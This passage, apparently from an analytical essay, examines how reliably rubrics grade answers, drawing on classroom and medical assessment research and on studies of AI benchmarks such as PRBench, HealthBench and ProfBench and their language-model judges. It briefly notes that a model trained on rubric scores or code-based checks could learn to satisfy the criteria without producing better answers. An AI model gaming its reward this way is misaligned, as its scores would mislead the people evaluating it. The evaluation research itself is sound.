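Reviews of earlier research also find that rubrics help graders agree. The best known, *The use of scoring rubrics* by Jonsson and Svingby (2007), covered 75 studies. They concluded that rubrics raise agreement especially when the rubrics are specific to the task and analytic, meaning that the grader scores each criterion separately. Training graders or giving them sample scripts that illustrate each level also helps. Jonsson and Svingby did not think a rubric by itself makes a judgement valid. *A review of rubric use in higher education* likewise reports that rubrics tend to lead graders to interpret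 students' work fairly similarly, and calls for more attention to validity.

The conditions matter because people can read the same criterion differently. ASCD's *Making Assessment Meaningful*, an article for American teachers, quotes a specialist named Spandel, who reports very high reliability "for teachers who are able to assimilate and accept the criteria", which leaves out teachers who don't accept them. Nagl cites studies in which graders using the same rubric still differed in severity, and one in which law marking was inconsistent despite shared criteria because nobody had moderated the grades.

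Organisers of high-stakes exams therefore train and monitor graders as well as giving them a rubric. Graders first practise on the same set of scripts. Organisers later add scripts with known scores to identify graders whose standards have drifted, and they may have two people grade each answer independently. Self-contained criteria replace some of this training, but not where graders must still use judgement, such as when deciding whether an answer explains an argument adequately.

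### Criteria that are too vague or too narrow

The features that make a rubric reliable can make it less useful for other purposes. The American assessment researcher James Popham complained in *What's Wrong—and What's Right—with Rubrics* (1997) that most rubrics had no educational value. Some had criteria too general to guide teachers or students. They might define the top level as a superior response that attends to the nuances of the task, which doesn't explain what makes a response superior.

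Other rubrics were too specific to one task. Popham describes a test that shows a cross-section of a vacuum bottle and asks which materials people had to invent before such bottles could come into wide use. Every criterion concerns that picture, so teachers can't use the criteria to plan lessons that build skills for other tasks. Popham suspected that test publishers liked such criteria because they made scoring faster and agreement between scorers more likely. He preferred three to five teachable criteria, such as organisation or supporting detail, and advised rubric writers to put better teaching ahead of agreement if they couldn't have both.

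By this standard, PRBench's rubrics are far too narrow. They have up to 30 criteria, many about a single precedent or formula. But Popham was writing about classrooms, and a benchmark doesn't have to teach anyone how to write a legal memo. His objection is stronger when developers use rubric scores as training rewards, because a model could then learn to meet particular tasks' criteria without acquiring the underlying skill. Popham warned that teachers had made the same mistake by treating the test as if it were the skill.

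*Making Assessment Meaningful with Rubrics* reports a check suggested by Grant Wiggins, another American assessment specialist. If a student can score highly on every criterion and still do the task badly, the criteria are wrong. To find this problem, somebody has to judge the work as a whole and compare that judgement with the rubric score, because agreement between graders can't reveal it.

### Checklists and experts' ratings in medicine

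Medical educators have made this comparison many times. In a clinical skills exam, candidates typically move between stations where they examine a patient, often an actor, or carry out a procedure. The examiner can use a checklist to record whether each of a set of observable actions took place. *Measuring competence in central venous catheterization* describes the alternative, a global rating scale, on which the examiner rates the overall performance, or broad aspects of it, from poor to excellent. A checklist is much like a rubric of presence criteria, and a global rating is close to a holistic judgement.

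In 1998, Regehr and colleagues reported on an exam that tested surgical trainees' technical skills at several stations. Experts' global ratings were more consistent across stations than checklist scores and had better construct validity, which in such an exam largely means that they distinguished better between levels of training. Giving the experts a checklist as well did not improve their global ratings. These results challenged many educators' expectation that checklists would be more objective.

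*OSCE Checklists Do Not Capture Increasing Levels of Expertise* (Hodges et al., 1999) compared 14 medical students on clinical placements, 14 family medicine residents and 14 practising family physicians. An OSCE is an objective structured clinical examination, the kind of exam described above. Each participant did two 15-minute interviews with actors playing patients, and an examiner scored every interview on both a yes/no checklist and global scales. The experienced physicians scored significantly higher than the students and residents on the global scales, but significantly lower on the checklist.

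A likely reason is that experienced doctors recognise the pattern after a few answers and then ask only what they still need to know, while students work through every symptom. The checklist gives points for each question on the list, so doctors lose points for the questions they skip. A legal rubric could similarly penalise a memo that goes straight to the decisive argument.

However, the study doesn't show that the global ratings were right. Hodges and colleagues also asked for a diagnosis after two minutes and again at the end, and the three groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. The examiners may have recognised real skill that the diagnosis didn't measure. They may also have been impressed by the assured manner that doctors acquire with practice. A reassuring manner is part of good care when a doctor talks to a patient, but in a written answer it is the kind of style that rubric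 grading is supposed to ignore.

In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, examiners scored 144 participants in an emergency care course with a checklist, a nine-item competency scale and a global scale. The checklist was the least reliable. Its scores correlated at only 0.19 with the global ratings, while the global and competency ratings correlated at 0.85 with each other. That higher correlation may partly reflect a halo effect if the same examiner filled in both scales. Scores on a separate knowledge test, a more independent comparison, correlated at 0.27 with the global ratings and 0.14 with the checklist. This favours the global ratings, but both correlations are weak.

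The strongest evidence in defence of checklists comes from Ilgen and colleagues (2015). They reviewed 45 studies that had used a checklist and a global scale together in simulated medical tasks, and combined the results of studies that reported the same statistic:

| | Checklist | Global rating |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between examiners | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Consistency across stations | 0.69 | 0.80 |

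Examiners agreed about equally well whether they used checklists or global ratings, and the two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.76. Ilgen and colleagues thought that checklists had performed better than earlier work suggested, including at distinguishing more skilled trainees from less skilled ones. They still saw advantages in global ratings, which were more consistent across stations, could be used for many tasks without rewriting, and might better capture the nuances of expertise.

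This review and Hodges's study probably differ largely because of the tasks involved. Many of the reviewed studies concerned surgery and other technical procedures, where the steps are often predictable. *Reliability and Discriminant Validity of a Checklist for Surgical Scrubbing, Gowning and Gloving* reports an intraclass correlation of 0.99 for a 22-item checklist, which also separated novices from more experienced staff. There is more or less one correct way to put on sterile gloves, but there are many good ways to reach a diagnosis in a psychiatric interview or to defend a man charged with illegal wiretapping.

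The type of scale may also matter. *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* tested 45 physicians on heart ultrasound and found that a checklist and a global scale could both distinguish levels of expertise. The checklist scored each item on a five-point scale instead of yes or no, and its designers offered this as an explanation for its success. If they are right, the yes/no verdicts of AI rubrics narrow the grader's discretion but may lose information about skill.

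### Quality that only appears in the whole

The Australian assessment researcher Royce Sadler argued in 2009 that such problems follow from fixing the criteria in advance. His *Indeterminacy in the Use of Preset Criteria for Assessment and Grading* concerns university coursework. He observed that experienced teachers sometimes judge a piece of work outstanding even though it is not outstanding on each criterion, or mediocre even though it gets high marks on every criterion. If they trust their overall judgement, the criteria have failed to represent it.

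Adding the missing criterion doesn't solve the problem in general. Sadler thought that experts know far more criteria than they could list, and that many become relevant only when a particular piece of work brings them to mind. A partner in a law firm might not think to require that a memo put its best argument first until she reads one where that argument appears on page eight. She can add that criterion, but the next memo may fail in a new way. Criteria also overlap and affect each other. The value of a bold argument depends on how well the writer supports it, so separate points for boldness and support may not add up to their combined value.

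This is a serious objection to claims that a rubric covers everything a perfect answer would contain. It applies less to a modest rubric that checks whether an answer gets essential facts right. Sadler's argument also depends on how far one trusts the expert's overall impression. When a rubric and an impression disagree, the expert may have noticed something the rubric omits, or good prose may have swayed her. Klein and Hart studied grades based on experts' overall impressions and found that longer answers tended to get higher grades. One could test for the influence of style by rewriting the work in plainer prose, with the same content, and checking whether the expert's impression changes.

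### Comparative judgement

Comparative judgement tries to keep the expert's overall impression while making it more reliable. It is a form of pairwise comparison, so no judge sets a mark and differences in severity disappear. A statistical model turns the judges' choices into a scale. In its common form, if essays A and B have qualities a and b, the probability that a judge prefers A is:

1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

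Two equally good essays each have a 50% chance of winning. If one essay is one unit better, its chance rises to 73%, and with a two-unit lead it is 88%. The computer looks for the quality scores that best fit all the choices.

Schools already use comparative judgement to assess writing. Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026), in *The black box of AI assessment*, report that two people judging creative writing agree on which essay is better about 85% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.70. The figure depends on how much the paired essays differ in quality, since almost anyone can tell a very good essay from a very bad one. Christodoulou and Wheadon are the director of education and the chief executive of No More Marking, which sells comparative judgement to schools, so they have a commercial interest in the method, as Scale AI does in rubrics.

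They acknowledge that agreement isn't enough. A system that rewarded essays only for length would be highly consistent, but teachers would eventually teach children to be long-winded. Comparative judgement has no built-in safeguard against this, because nobody tells the judges what to ignore. Christodoulou reports that when human judges strongly disagree with the company's AI judges, it is often because the person pressed the wrong button or was misled by bad handwriting. The AI judges agree with the human ones 82–83% of the time, though this could be partly because they share a taste in style.

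In law, Yang and colleagues found that attorneys were better at ranking answers of different quality when they compared them in pairs than when they used rubrics. The results from schools and medicine make this plausible. They also raise the question of how much of the advantage of comparing in pairs came from the attorneys' legal judgement and how much from the polish of the better answers.

### Whether anyone can challenge the grade

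Nagl accepts that pairwise comparison may rank answers better, but still prefers rubrics for exams because candidates can challenge them. If an examiner denies points because an answer lacks an argument the rubric requires, the candidate can show where she made it or argue that the criterion is wrong. If the examiner only prefers another answer, the candidate has nothing specific to dispute. Her result also depends on which other answers hers was compared with, so she cannot tell from it whether she met a fixed standard.

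German law entitles candidates to the essential reasons for a grade, and courts can check whether an examiner has marked a defensible answer wrong. Graders can make this mistake by applying a rubric mechanically, which is why Goethe University Frankfurt's *Korrekturleitfaden*, a guide for graders, warns against rigidly following the model solution.

Rubric grading has a smaller advantage over ordinary holistic grading than over a preference stated without reasons, because an examiner who grades holistically can still explain the grade in writing, and the candidate can challenge that explanation. German law doesn't require a points scheme or a reason for every point. The examiner may, however, write the explanation to justify a grade based on something else, such as the length of the script. A rubric written beforehand makes this harder, though an examiner can still read a vague criterion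 generously for a script she likes.

Whether students can contest a grade also depends on what examiners disclose. Strecker and colleagues discuss the fear that students will haggle over every point, and suggest as a possible compromise giving them only the final grade and detailed comments, which would leave them unable to check the points. Nagl, who works on rubric-based judges and acknowledges that this may bias the review, would have the judge quote the passage that earns each credit.

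Outside experts, as well as the developers whose models are scored, might object to how an AI benchmark grades answers. A New Hampshire defence lawyer can read PRBench's sample rubric and dispute the penalty for mentioning suppression of evidence. She could not do this if Scale AI had reported only that an unnamed lawyer preferred one memo to another. A published rubric can still be wrong, and her objection improves the benchmark only if its makers change it.

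## Agreement studies: do graders reach the same verdict on a criterion?

Under PRBench's rules, a criterion is objective if most readers would agree on whether an answer meets it. Researchers can test this by having several people apply the same rubric to the same answers. PRBench, HealthBench and ProfBench all report such tests with experts, and agreement ranged from modest to almost perfect.

### PRBench's two agreement figures

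Akyürek and colleagues had two experts grade answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 PRBench tasks. For each criterion, the experts marked whether the answer met it. Three language models graded the same answers, and the researchers measured agreement with kappa and macro F1. For two graders, A and B, the F1 for the verdict "met" is:

F1 = 2 × (criteria both mark "met") / (criteria A marks "met" + criteria B marks "met")

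Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Suppose graders A and B each mark 80 of 100 criteria as met, and they agree on 73 that are met and 13 that are not. F1 is 146/160 = 0.91 for "met" and 26/40 = 0.65 for "not met", so macro F1 is 0.78. Kappa is 0.56. A grader who marked everything as met would agree with A on 80% of the criteria but have a macro F1 of only 0.44 and a kappa of 0.

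| Compared with an expert | Kappa | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |

Each model's figure is the average of its agreement with the two experts. Both o4-mini and GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, so Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini, the cheaper model, as PRBench's judge.

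The experts' two figures are slightly inconsistent if they come from the same yes/no verdicts, because macro F1 then can't exceed (1 + kappa)/2, which here is 0.795. The models' figures are all within this limit. Akyürek and colleagues may have averaged the experts' two measures in different ways, or one of the figures may be wrong. Either way, the two better judges are close to the experts.

A kappa of 0.589 is far below the 1 that a mechanical check would achieve, such as a computer search of a memo for the name *Glik v. Cunniffe*. If each expert marked half the criteria as met, this kappa would mean they disagreed on about one criterion in five. If the disagreements were random, their scores for a single answer on a rubric with 17 equally weighted criteria would differ by about 0.09 on average. Over 1,100 tasks these differences would almost cancel out, so a model's average score could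 be stable even though its score on any one memo was not.

PRBench's other agreement figure, 93.9%, is much higher because it measures the share of criteria that independent reviewers endorsed without applying them to answers. The paper calls this "agreement between experts on the validity of rubrics", which readers could easily mistake for agreement about grades. The figure is also not corrected for chance, so reviewers who tended to approve whatever a colleague had written would produce a high percentage.

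An expert can approve a criterion and still find it hard to apply. The finance rubric about a bank's liquidity gives 10 points to an answer that "explicitly defines a single point of failure to be used everywhere". Bank treasurers might all endorse that requirement but disagree about whether an answer meets it if the answer defines such a threshold and later uses a different one. The same rubric's requirement for at least three numerical early-warning triggers is easier to apply, because a grader can mostly just count them.

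### HealthBench and ProfBench

HealthBench provides far more data on agreement. OpenAI published 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each of which is one criterion applied to one response. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed these verdicts independently and found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. They marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, so chance agreement would be 0.77² + 0.23² = 0.646. That gives an approximate kappa of:

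(0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646) = 0.36

This is only an approximation, because about 6% of the cases had more than two graders. OpenAI's judge, GPT-4.1, had a macro F1 of 0.709 with the physicians, while the physicians' macro F1 with each other ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the conversation's theme. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written search summaries on medical questions, reports a repeat of the check on a sample of 3,000 responses, in which GPT-4.1 scored 0.707.

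These verdicts cover only HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria, which are general enough to apply to many conversations. Most HealthBench criteria are specific to one conversation, including 85% of the 41,180 that the Google study used. Physicians may well agree more on specific criteria, which leave less to interpret, but OpenAI's validation data can't confirm this.

HealthBench's successor, HealthBench Professional, is based on clinicians' real conversations with AI. At least three physicians adjudicated every example over three rounds of review, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a summary for healthcare providers. Adjudication can remove mistakes from a rubric, but the consensus doesn't show how often the physicians would have reached the same verdict independently. This matters for the benchmark's main result, that GPT-5.4, used in OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians,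 scored higher than physicians who had unlimited time and web access (Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026).

Agreement was much higher in ProfBench. Experts graded three models' answers to 80 tasks, giving 7,347 verdicts, each with a short justification. Wang and colleagues then had two more experts in the same field regrade 1,127 response-criterion pairs, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders, was 0.912. The model judges matched the experts much less closely than the experts matched each other. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a macro F1 of 0.792, and GPT-4.1 had 0.763.

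For yes/no verdicts, kappa is at least 2 × macro F1 − 1, which allows a rough comparison between the two measures. The "at least" figures below come from this formula.

| Benchmark | Kappa between experts | Kappa between judge and experts |
|---|---|---|
| PRBench | 0.59 | 0.60 (o4-mini) |
| HealthBench | about 0.36 | at least 0.42 (GPT-4.1) |
| ProfBench | 0.91 | at least 0.58 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

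A judge can easily agree with experts as well as they agree with each other if the experts often disagree. The judges for PRBench and ProfBench seem to have agreed with experts about equally well, but the PRBench judge matched human performance only because its human experts had such frequent disagreements.

ProfBench's experts may have agreed so often because the criteria are precise. One requires an answer to calculate the annual growth of defence spending by dividing the 2024 figure by the 2020 figure, taking the fourth root and subtracting 1. But if precision were the whole explanation, the judges should have done better too. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a macro F1 of 0.873 in physics but only 0.702 in chemistry and 0.719 in finance. Perhaps checking these criteria takes expertise that the judges lacked. The experts' kappa would also be too high if the second group could see the first group's verdicts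 and justifications, so it would be valuable to repeat the study with graders who definitely could not see them.

The judges' errors had little effect on the average scores in ProfBench. The judge that Wang and colleagues chose, a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored each of the three models within 1.3 points of the experts' score. Errors of this size matter more when models are close together. OpenAI's o3 led xAI's Grok 4 by 0.9 points in the experts' scores and by 3.0 in the judge's.

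### Which criteria divide graders

The best data on which kinds of criteria cause disagreement come from language models rather than people. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash grade reports from three AI research systems on ResearcherBench, a benchmark with 65 questions about AI research and 931 criteria. The two judges disagreed in 600 of 2,793 comparisons (21.5%), for a kappa of 0.53. Rao and Callison-Burch grouped the criteria by keyword, and some criteria fell into several groups.

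| Kind of criterion | Comparisons | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative | 30 | 36.7% |
| Critical analysis | 513 | 27.9% |
| Mention | 1,107 | 21.5% |
| Explanation | 2,061 | 21.1% |
| Comparison | 597 | 19.8% |
| Listing | 27 | 14.8% |
| Depth | 84 | 14.3% |

The judges often disagreed on criteria about critical analysis, which is unsurprising because these require a grader to assess how well a report evaluates strengths or limitations. Their disagreement on "mention" criteria, which was no lower than average, is a bigger problem for the claim of objectivity because checking whether a report mentions something should be among the simplest tasks for a grader.

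The low figures for listing and depth are less reliable. The 27 comparisons for listing come from only nine criteria applied to three reports, and the judges disagreed four times. The high figure for quantitative criteria comes from only ten criteria. Human experts might disagree about different criteria than these two models did.

In 75% of the disagreements, Gemini 3 Flash marked the criterion as met and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not. Gemini was therefore the more lenient grader even though the verdicts were yes/no, and averaging over many tasks would not remove the difference. Gemini's average score for OpenAI's research system was 0.15 higher than Claude's, but its average for xAI's system was only 0.04 higher. As a result, OpenAI's lead over xAI was 0.04 with Claude as the judge and 0.15 with Gemini.

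Both judges still ranked the three systems in the same order overall, but they agreed on the full order for only 15 of 65 individual questions. Their kappa was lowest (0.40) for the system both ranked best, and highest (0.65) for the one both ranked worst. This is unfortunate for a benchmark, since telling strong systems apart is usually harder and more useful than identifying a weak one.

Borgohain and Mariathas found that whether HealthBench's physicians disagreed depended mostly on the particular case. The choice of criterion explained only 3.6–6.9% of the variation, and leaving out the verdicts of seven outlying physicians reduced the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Physicians tended to agree about clearly good or bad responses and to split over borderline ones, although the way the researchers measured quality partly produces this pattern.

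Physicians also disagreed more often when the conversation was ambiguous or lacked important context. They disagreed in 28.0% of these cases, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and 13.4% of cases where the only uncertainty was in the medicine itself. Physicians can apparently agree on how a response should handle a question with no settled medical answer, but have more trouble when they don't know enough about the patient. Even so, these categories explained only about 3% of the variation.

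Borgohain and Mariathas go beyond their evidence when they conclude that better rubrics alone won't raise the ceiling on agreement. Their data show how much disagreement varies among 34 fairly general criteria, but not what would happen if experts replaced those criteria with specific ones.

RubricsTree, a Google system, offers some evidence that specific criteria help. Physicians and other experts developed its more than 100 yes/no criteria for judging personal health advice (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). A judge using them had a kappa of 0.787 with a separate panel of six experts, compared with 0.431 for a judge applying general principles. Agreement was perfect for questions about a user's health data, but kappa was only 0.657 for explanations. RubricsTree also selects which criteria apply to each question, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from making the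 criteria specific.

### Criteria that leave the judgement open

Some criteria follow most of the rules for a good rubric but leave the difficult decision to the grader. *ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) gives the example "does not overstate certainty". Suppose a man asks about chest pain that began after he moved some furniture. An AI system replies that he has almost certainly strained a muscle and should see a doctor if the pain gets worse. The criterion tests one thing, has a yes/no answer, and would probably be approved by any physician who reviewed it. But one physician might think "almost certainly" is fair, while another would want to know the man's age and medical history before being so confident.

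The criterion isn't self-contained because it doesn't state how much certainty the evidence supports. An expert could replace it with "tells the man to have a doctor rule out a heart problem". That would be easier to check, but it would miss other kinds of overconfidence, such as promising that the pain will disappear within a week.

HealthBench's results suggest that criteria about certainty don't necessarily produce the most disagreement. Across its seven groups of criteria, physicians disagreed least often on the one about hedging, though still in 19.2% of cases, and most often on the one about seeking missing context, at 30.0%.

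A criterion can also be ambiguous because of how it relates to another. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini 3 Flash as a judge on university chemistry exams that human graders had already marked. One criterion gave credit for fully explaining the relationship between potential energy and ionization energy, and another for partially explaining it. On the "partially explains" criterion, the judge agreed with the human grader on only 15.6% of 32 answers, with a kappa of −0.385, which is worse than chance. The judge tended to give credit where the human did not, probably because the human graders reserved this criterion for students who had not earned full credit, while the judge counted a full explanation as a partial one too. Both readings are sensible, and the criterion's wording allows either.

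### Quoted evidence and criteria written as code

One response to vague criteria is to make the judge quote the passage that supports each verdict. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called RULERS that does this. A language model first turns the rubric into a fixed checklist, so the judge can't reinterpret it for each answer. For each item, the judge decides whether the required feature is absent, partly present or clearly present, and cites evidence. Software then checks, where possible, that the evidence appears in the text. The system uses up to 200 human-graded examples to adjust its scores to the human scale.

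RULERS usually agreed with human scores better than the other methods tested on essays, summaries and descriptions of data. The quotations contributed only a little to this agreement. Removing them lowered weighted kappa, which penalizes large differences in scores more than small ones, from 0.71 to 0.68 on one set of essays. Across the four datasets, the drop ranged from 0.02 to 0.05, and some of these drops were within the margin of error. Leaving out the final adjustment to the human scale reduced agreement more in every case.

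Quotations are probably more useful for checking a verdict than for reaching the right one. A quotation can show that an answer cites *Glik v. Cunniffe*, but not whether the answer about chest pain overstates certainty, because two physicians could quote "almost certainly" in support of opposite verdicts. Judges also can't easily quote evidence that something is absent. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a vague rubric may stay vague when their system turns it into a checklist.

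Dhole and colleagues use a language model to translate each criterion into a short computer program. The program can look for words, count features or apply different rules to different cases. It needs no judge and always gives the same answer the same score. The fastest set of programs ran about 192 times as fast as the language-model judge used for comparison.

The test measured how often the programs gave the better of two answers a higher score, rather than how often they agreed with experts on each criterion. Random guessing would pick the better answer half the time.

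| Dataset | Judge using written criteria | Best of nine sets of programs | GPT-5.5 without a rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments (ArgQuality) | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| General assistance (HelpSteer) | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Medical conversations (HealthBench) | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.64 |

The programs did well on arguments, but on HealthBench both the programs and the judge using written criteria, a small model called Qwen3-30B, were barely better than guessing. This is not a fair test of HealthBench's usual method, because the researchers gave the judge a short list of general criteria instead of the ones physicians wrote for each conversation. Taking the best of nine sets of programs also overstates how well the programs did.

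Grading a criterion with code makes the verdict reproducible, but the code can test something other than what the criterion describes. A programmer might implement "does not overstate certainty" as a search for words such as "definitely" and "certainly". The program would then penalize a doctor who wrote that a man with crushing chest pain should definitely call an ambulance. Dhole and colleagues also warn that a model could learn to satisfy such checks without giving a better answer.

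### Agreement without accuracy

When nearly every answer meets a criterion, a judge can agree with experts without distinguishing good answers from bad ones. One chemistry criterion required students to state that elements combine to form compounds, and almost all did. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the human grader on 93.1% of 29 answers, but kappa was 0. A judge that marked the criterion as met for every answer, without reading any, would have done equally well. The low kappa is a sign of this problem, but there were too few wrong answers to tell whether the judge would recognise one.

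A high kappa can also reflect a bias that graders share. The experts and the judges in PRBench's agreement study all read the same answers in their original wording, so if fluent prose made every grader more generous, that might increase their agreement.

Graders can agree perfectly on a criterion that shouldn't be in the rubric. For example, they would rarely disagree about whether the New Hampshire memo mentions suppression of evidence, even if most defence lawyers thought the rubric shouldn't deduct points for it.

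## Experiments that alter or remove the rubric

Agreement between graders doesn't show which part of the rubric produced it. To investigate this, researchers have kept the answers the same and changed the rubric the judge receives. They have removed parts of it, reversed its criteria, changed its order, split it up, and let language models write it.

### Removing the criteria and the official answer

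In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, published in August 2026, Jhen-Ke Lin used 24 questions from three Taiwanese national exams, in subjects from chemistry to Chinese. The questions called for short answers, essays, mathematical solutions and drawings (which the models described in words). A strong model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read the exam documents once and extracted a marking standard for each question. Each standard contained the official answer, if the exam board had published one, and any criteria with their scoring levels.

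Two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each answered the questions at three levels of reasoning effort, producing six answer sheets. Lin added a blank sheet and a sheet of official answers. The same six model configurations then each graded all eight sheets three times, giving 3,456 verdicts. The blank sheet always scored 0, and the official answers averaged 99.0% of full marks.

Which answer was graded explained 95.6% of the variance in scores, and which judge graded it explained only 0.2%. The first figure partly reflects differences between questions, because it is based on answers to both easy and hard ones. But the judges were almost interchangeable, and those from the most expensive tier gave nearly the same scores as the cheap ones. More reasoning effort raised Luna's score as a writer from 0.790 to 0.934, while more effort by a judge changed the scores it gave by at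 most 0.006.

To find out why, Lin had the judges regrade the answers to the 12 questions with the most detailed criteria, this time with less guidance.

| What the judge receives besides the question and answer | ICC | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Official answer, criteria and levels | 0.880 | – |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | +0.016 |
| Neither | 0.628 | +0.074 |

Removing the criteria and levels did not measurably change reliability. Removing the official answer as well made the judges more generous and less consistent, and their reasoning effort began to matter. They could still tell the writers apart on a mathematics question and a civics question that they could work out themselves. On questions that a judge could only check against the official answer, the spread between writers fell to about a third of what it had been.

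This suggests that most of the benefit comes from writing the answer into the standard, because the judge then doesn't have to solve the problem. Self-contained criteria are meant to do the same thing. The result doesn't support atomic criteria in the same way, since the judges did just as well without a list of criteria.

However, this doesn't mean benchmark makers should drop their criteria. In PRBench, the criteria contain the facts, so removing the criteria would remove the facts too, and questions like the New Hampshire one have no official answer to use instead.

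The experiment is small. Each judge graded each answer only once in the two reduced conditions, and only five of the 12 questions clearly separated the writers. Three of the 12 were essays for which the exam board had published no official answer, so removing the criteria left the judges with nothing to compare the answers with. No rubric had more than four criteria, far fewer than PRBench's. No human graded the answers, so the study shows that the judges were consistent but not that a teacher would have agreed with them.

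The essay results are the most worrying for anyone who wants to grade legal memos. The judges' scores for the six writers' essays stayed within 0.04 of one another both with full criteria and with no guidance, even though one essay rubric had 26 levels. The essays may have been equally good, or the judges may have failed to recognise better prose. Lin says only human graders could settle this.

*RAVEL* (2026) measured how often a judge put two texts by language models in the same order as people who had rated them from 1 to 5. Across the writing tasks, the judge matched the human order 88–92% of the time with the rubric in its instructions and 72–78% of the time without it. A rubric can therefore help a judge grade writing even where there is no single right answer.

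### Length and self-preference in the Taiwanese exams

Longer answers to the same question tended to score higher in Lin's study. Each judge's median rank correlation between length and score was between +0.60 and +0.74. The judges may have been biased toward long answers or, as with the law exams, the longer answers may have covered more.

Lin therefore compared the two families of writers. Luna's answers averaged about 230 characters and Sonnet's about 520, yet their average scores were almost identical, at 0.875 and 0.868. At high effort, Luna scored 0.055 higher than Sonnet. If judges gave credit for length itself, Sonnet should have had a clear advantage.

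This shows why the correlation isn't evidence of bias. It is weaker as evidence that there was no bias, because that conclusion assumes the two families' answers were otherwise about equally good. If Sonnet's answers were worse, a preference for length could have raised their scores to match Luna's. Without human grades, there is no independent measure of quality to check this assumption.

The judges showed no sign of self-preference either. Luna's judges gave Luna's answers an average of 0.874 and Sonnet's 0.886, while Sonnet's judges gave them 0.861 and 0.864 respectively. But the experiment used only one model from each family, and short exam questions leave little room for favouritism, so this evidence is weaker than that from the larger study by Pombal and colleagues.

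### Reversing what a criterion means

If a judge follows the rubric, reversing a criterion should change its verdict. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* with 1,000 HealthBench conversations. They left the answers from two small models, Gemma and LLaMA, unchanged and had a third, Mistral-7B, rewrite each criterion to mean the opposite. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, reversed its verdict for only 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of LLaMA's.

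| Judge's verdicts on the original and reversed criteria | Gemma's answers | LLaMA's answers |
|---|---|---|
| One met, the other not met | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| Both not met | 82.4% | 64.7% |
| Both met | 0.8% | 3.1% |

A verdict of "not met" for both versions of a criterion can be correct, so these figures may be less damaging than they seem. Suppose a criterion requires an answer to tell a patient to see a doctor within a day, and the reversed version requires it to tell the patient not to. An answer that doesn't mention seeing a doctor meets neither. Weak models probably leave out much of what HealthBench's physicians wanted, so this could happen often. Bagaria and colleagues checked by hand that the reversed criteria had the opposite meaning, but that doesn't guarantee that every answer meets one version or the other. Verdicts of "met" for both versions are harder to justify, but they were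 rare.

A companion test largely avoids this problem. Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion the same and had Mistral-7B write one answer that met it and one that violated it. The judge gave the right verdict on both answers in only 37.7% of the 493 pairs, and the wrong verdict on both in 17.8%. The full results imply that it marked 59% of the satisfactory answers as met, but also 40% of the unsatisfactory ones. It was therefore right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of Mistral-7B's answers may not have met or violated the criterion as intended, although the researchers also checked these.

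The judge was clearly poor at this task. Bagaria and colleagues say the problem isn't model capacity, but they tested only one judge, Qwen2.5-7B, which is far weaker than the judges in Lin's study or the GPT-4.1 judge that OpenAI uses for HealthBench. Lin acknowledges not having tested how weak a model can be before it stops applying a rubric properly, and Qwen2.5-7B may well be below that point, at least for medical conversations. Running the same tests with a strong judge, and with criteria reversed by physicians, would show whether the problem extends beyond this experiment.

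Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdict from the criterion alone. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the two verdicts, was 80–88%, compared with 50% for guessing. They see this as a sign that the wording of a criterion influences the judge. It may instead show that some criteria are harder to meet than others, which would make verdicts predictable even if the judge graded fairly.

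### The order of scores and criteria

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) found in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that the order in which a rubric lists its scores affects which score a judge chooses. Grading one answer at a time was supposed to avoid the position effects of pairwise comparison, but a judge choosing a score from a list is also answering a multiple-choice question. They gave six open-weight models a five-point scale in ten orders, so that each score appeared equally often in each position. A judge with no position bias would choose each position 20% of the time.

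On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first position, choosing it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. The larger GPT-OSS-120B was nearly even. Telling the judges to ignore the order hardly helped, but showing them worked examples for both ends of the scale reduced the bias by about a third.

The position bias remained when the scale had only two levels. The reported bias is equivalent to choosing the favoured position about 59% of the time for Gemma-3-27B and about 52% for GPT-OSS-20B, instead of 50%. These scales measured broad qualities such as the coherence of a summary, so the bias might be smaller for factual criteria.

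When a judge scored several criteria in one request, the order of the criteria also affected the scores. Moving a criterion to a different place in the list changed its average score by as much as 0.80 points on the five-point scale. Giving each criterion its own request removes this effect but not the bias from the order of the scores.

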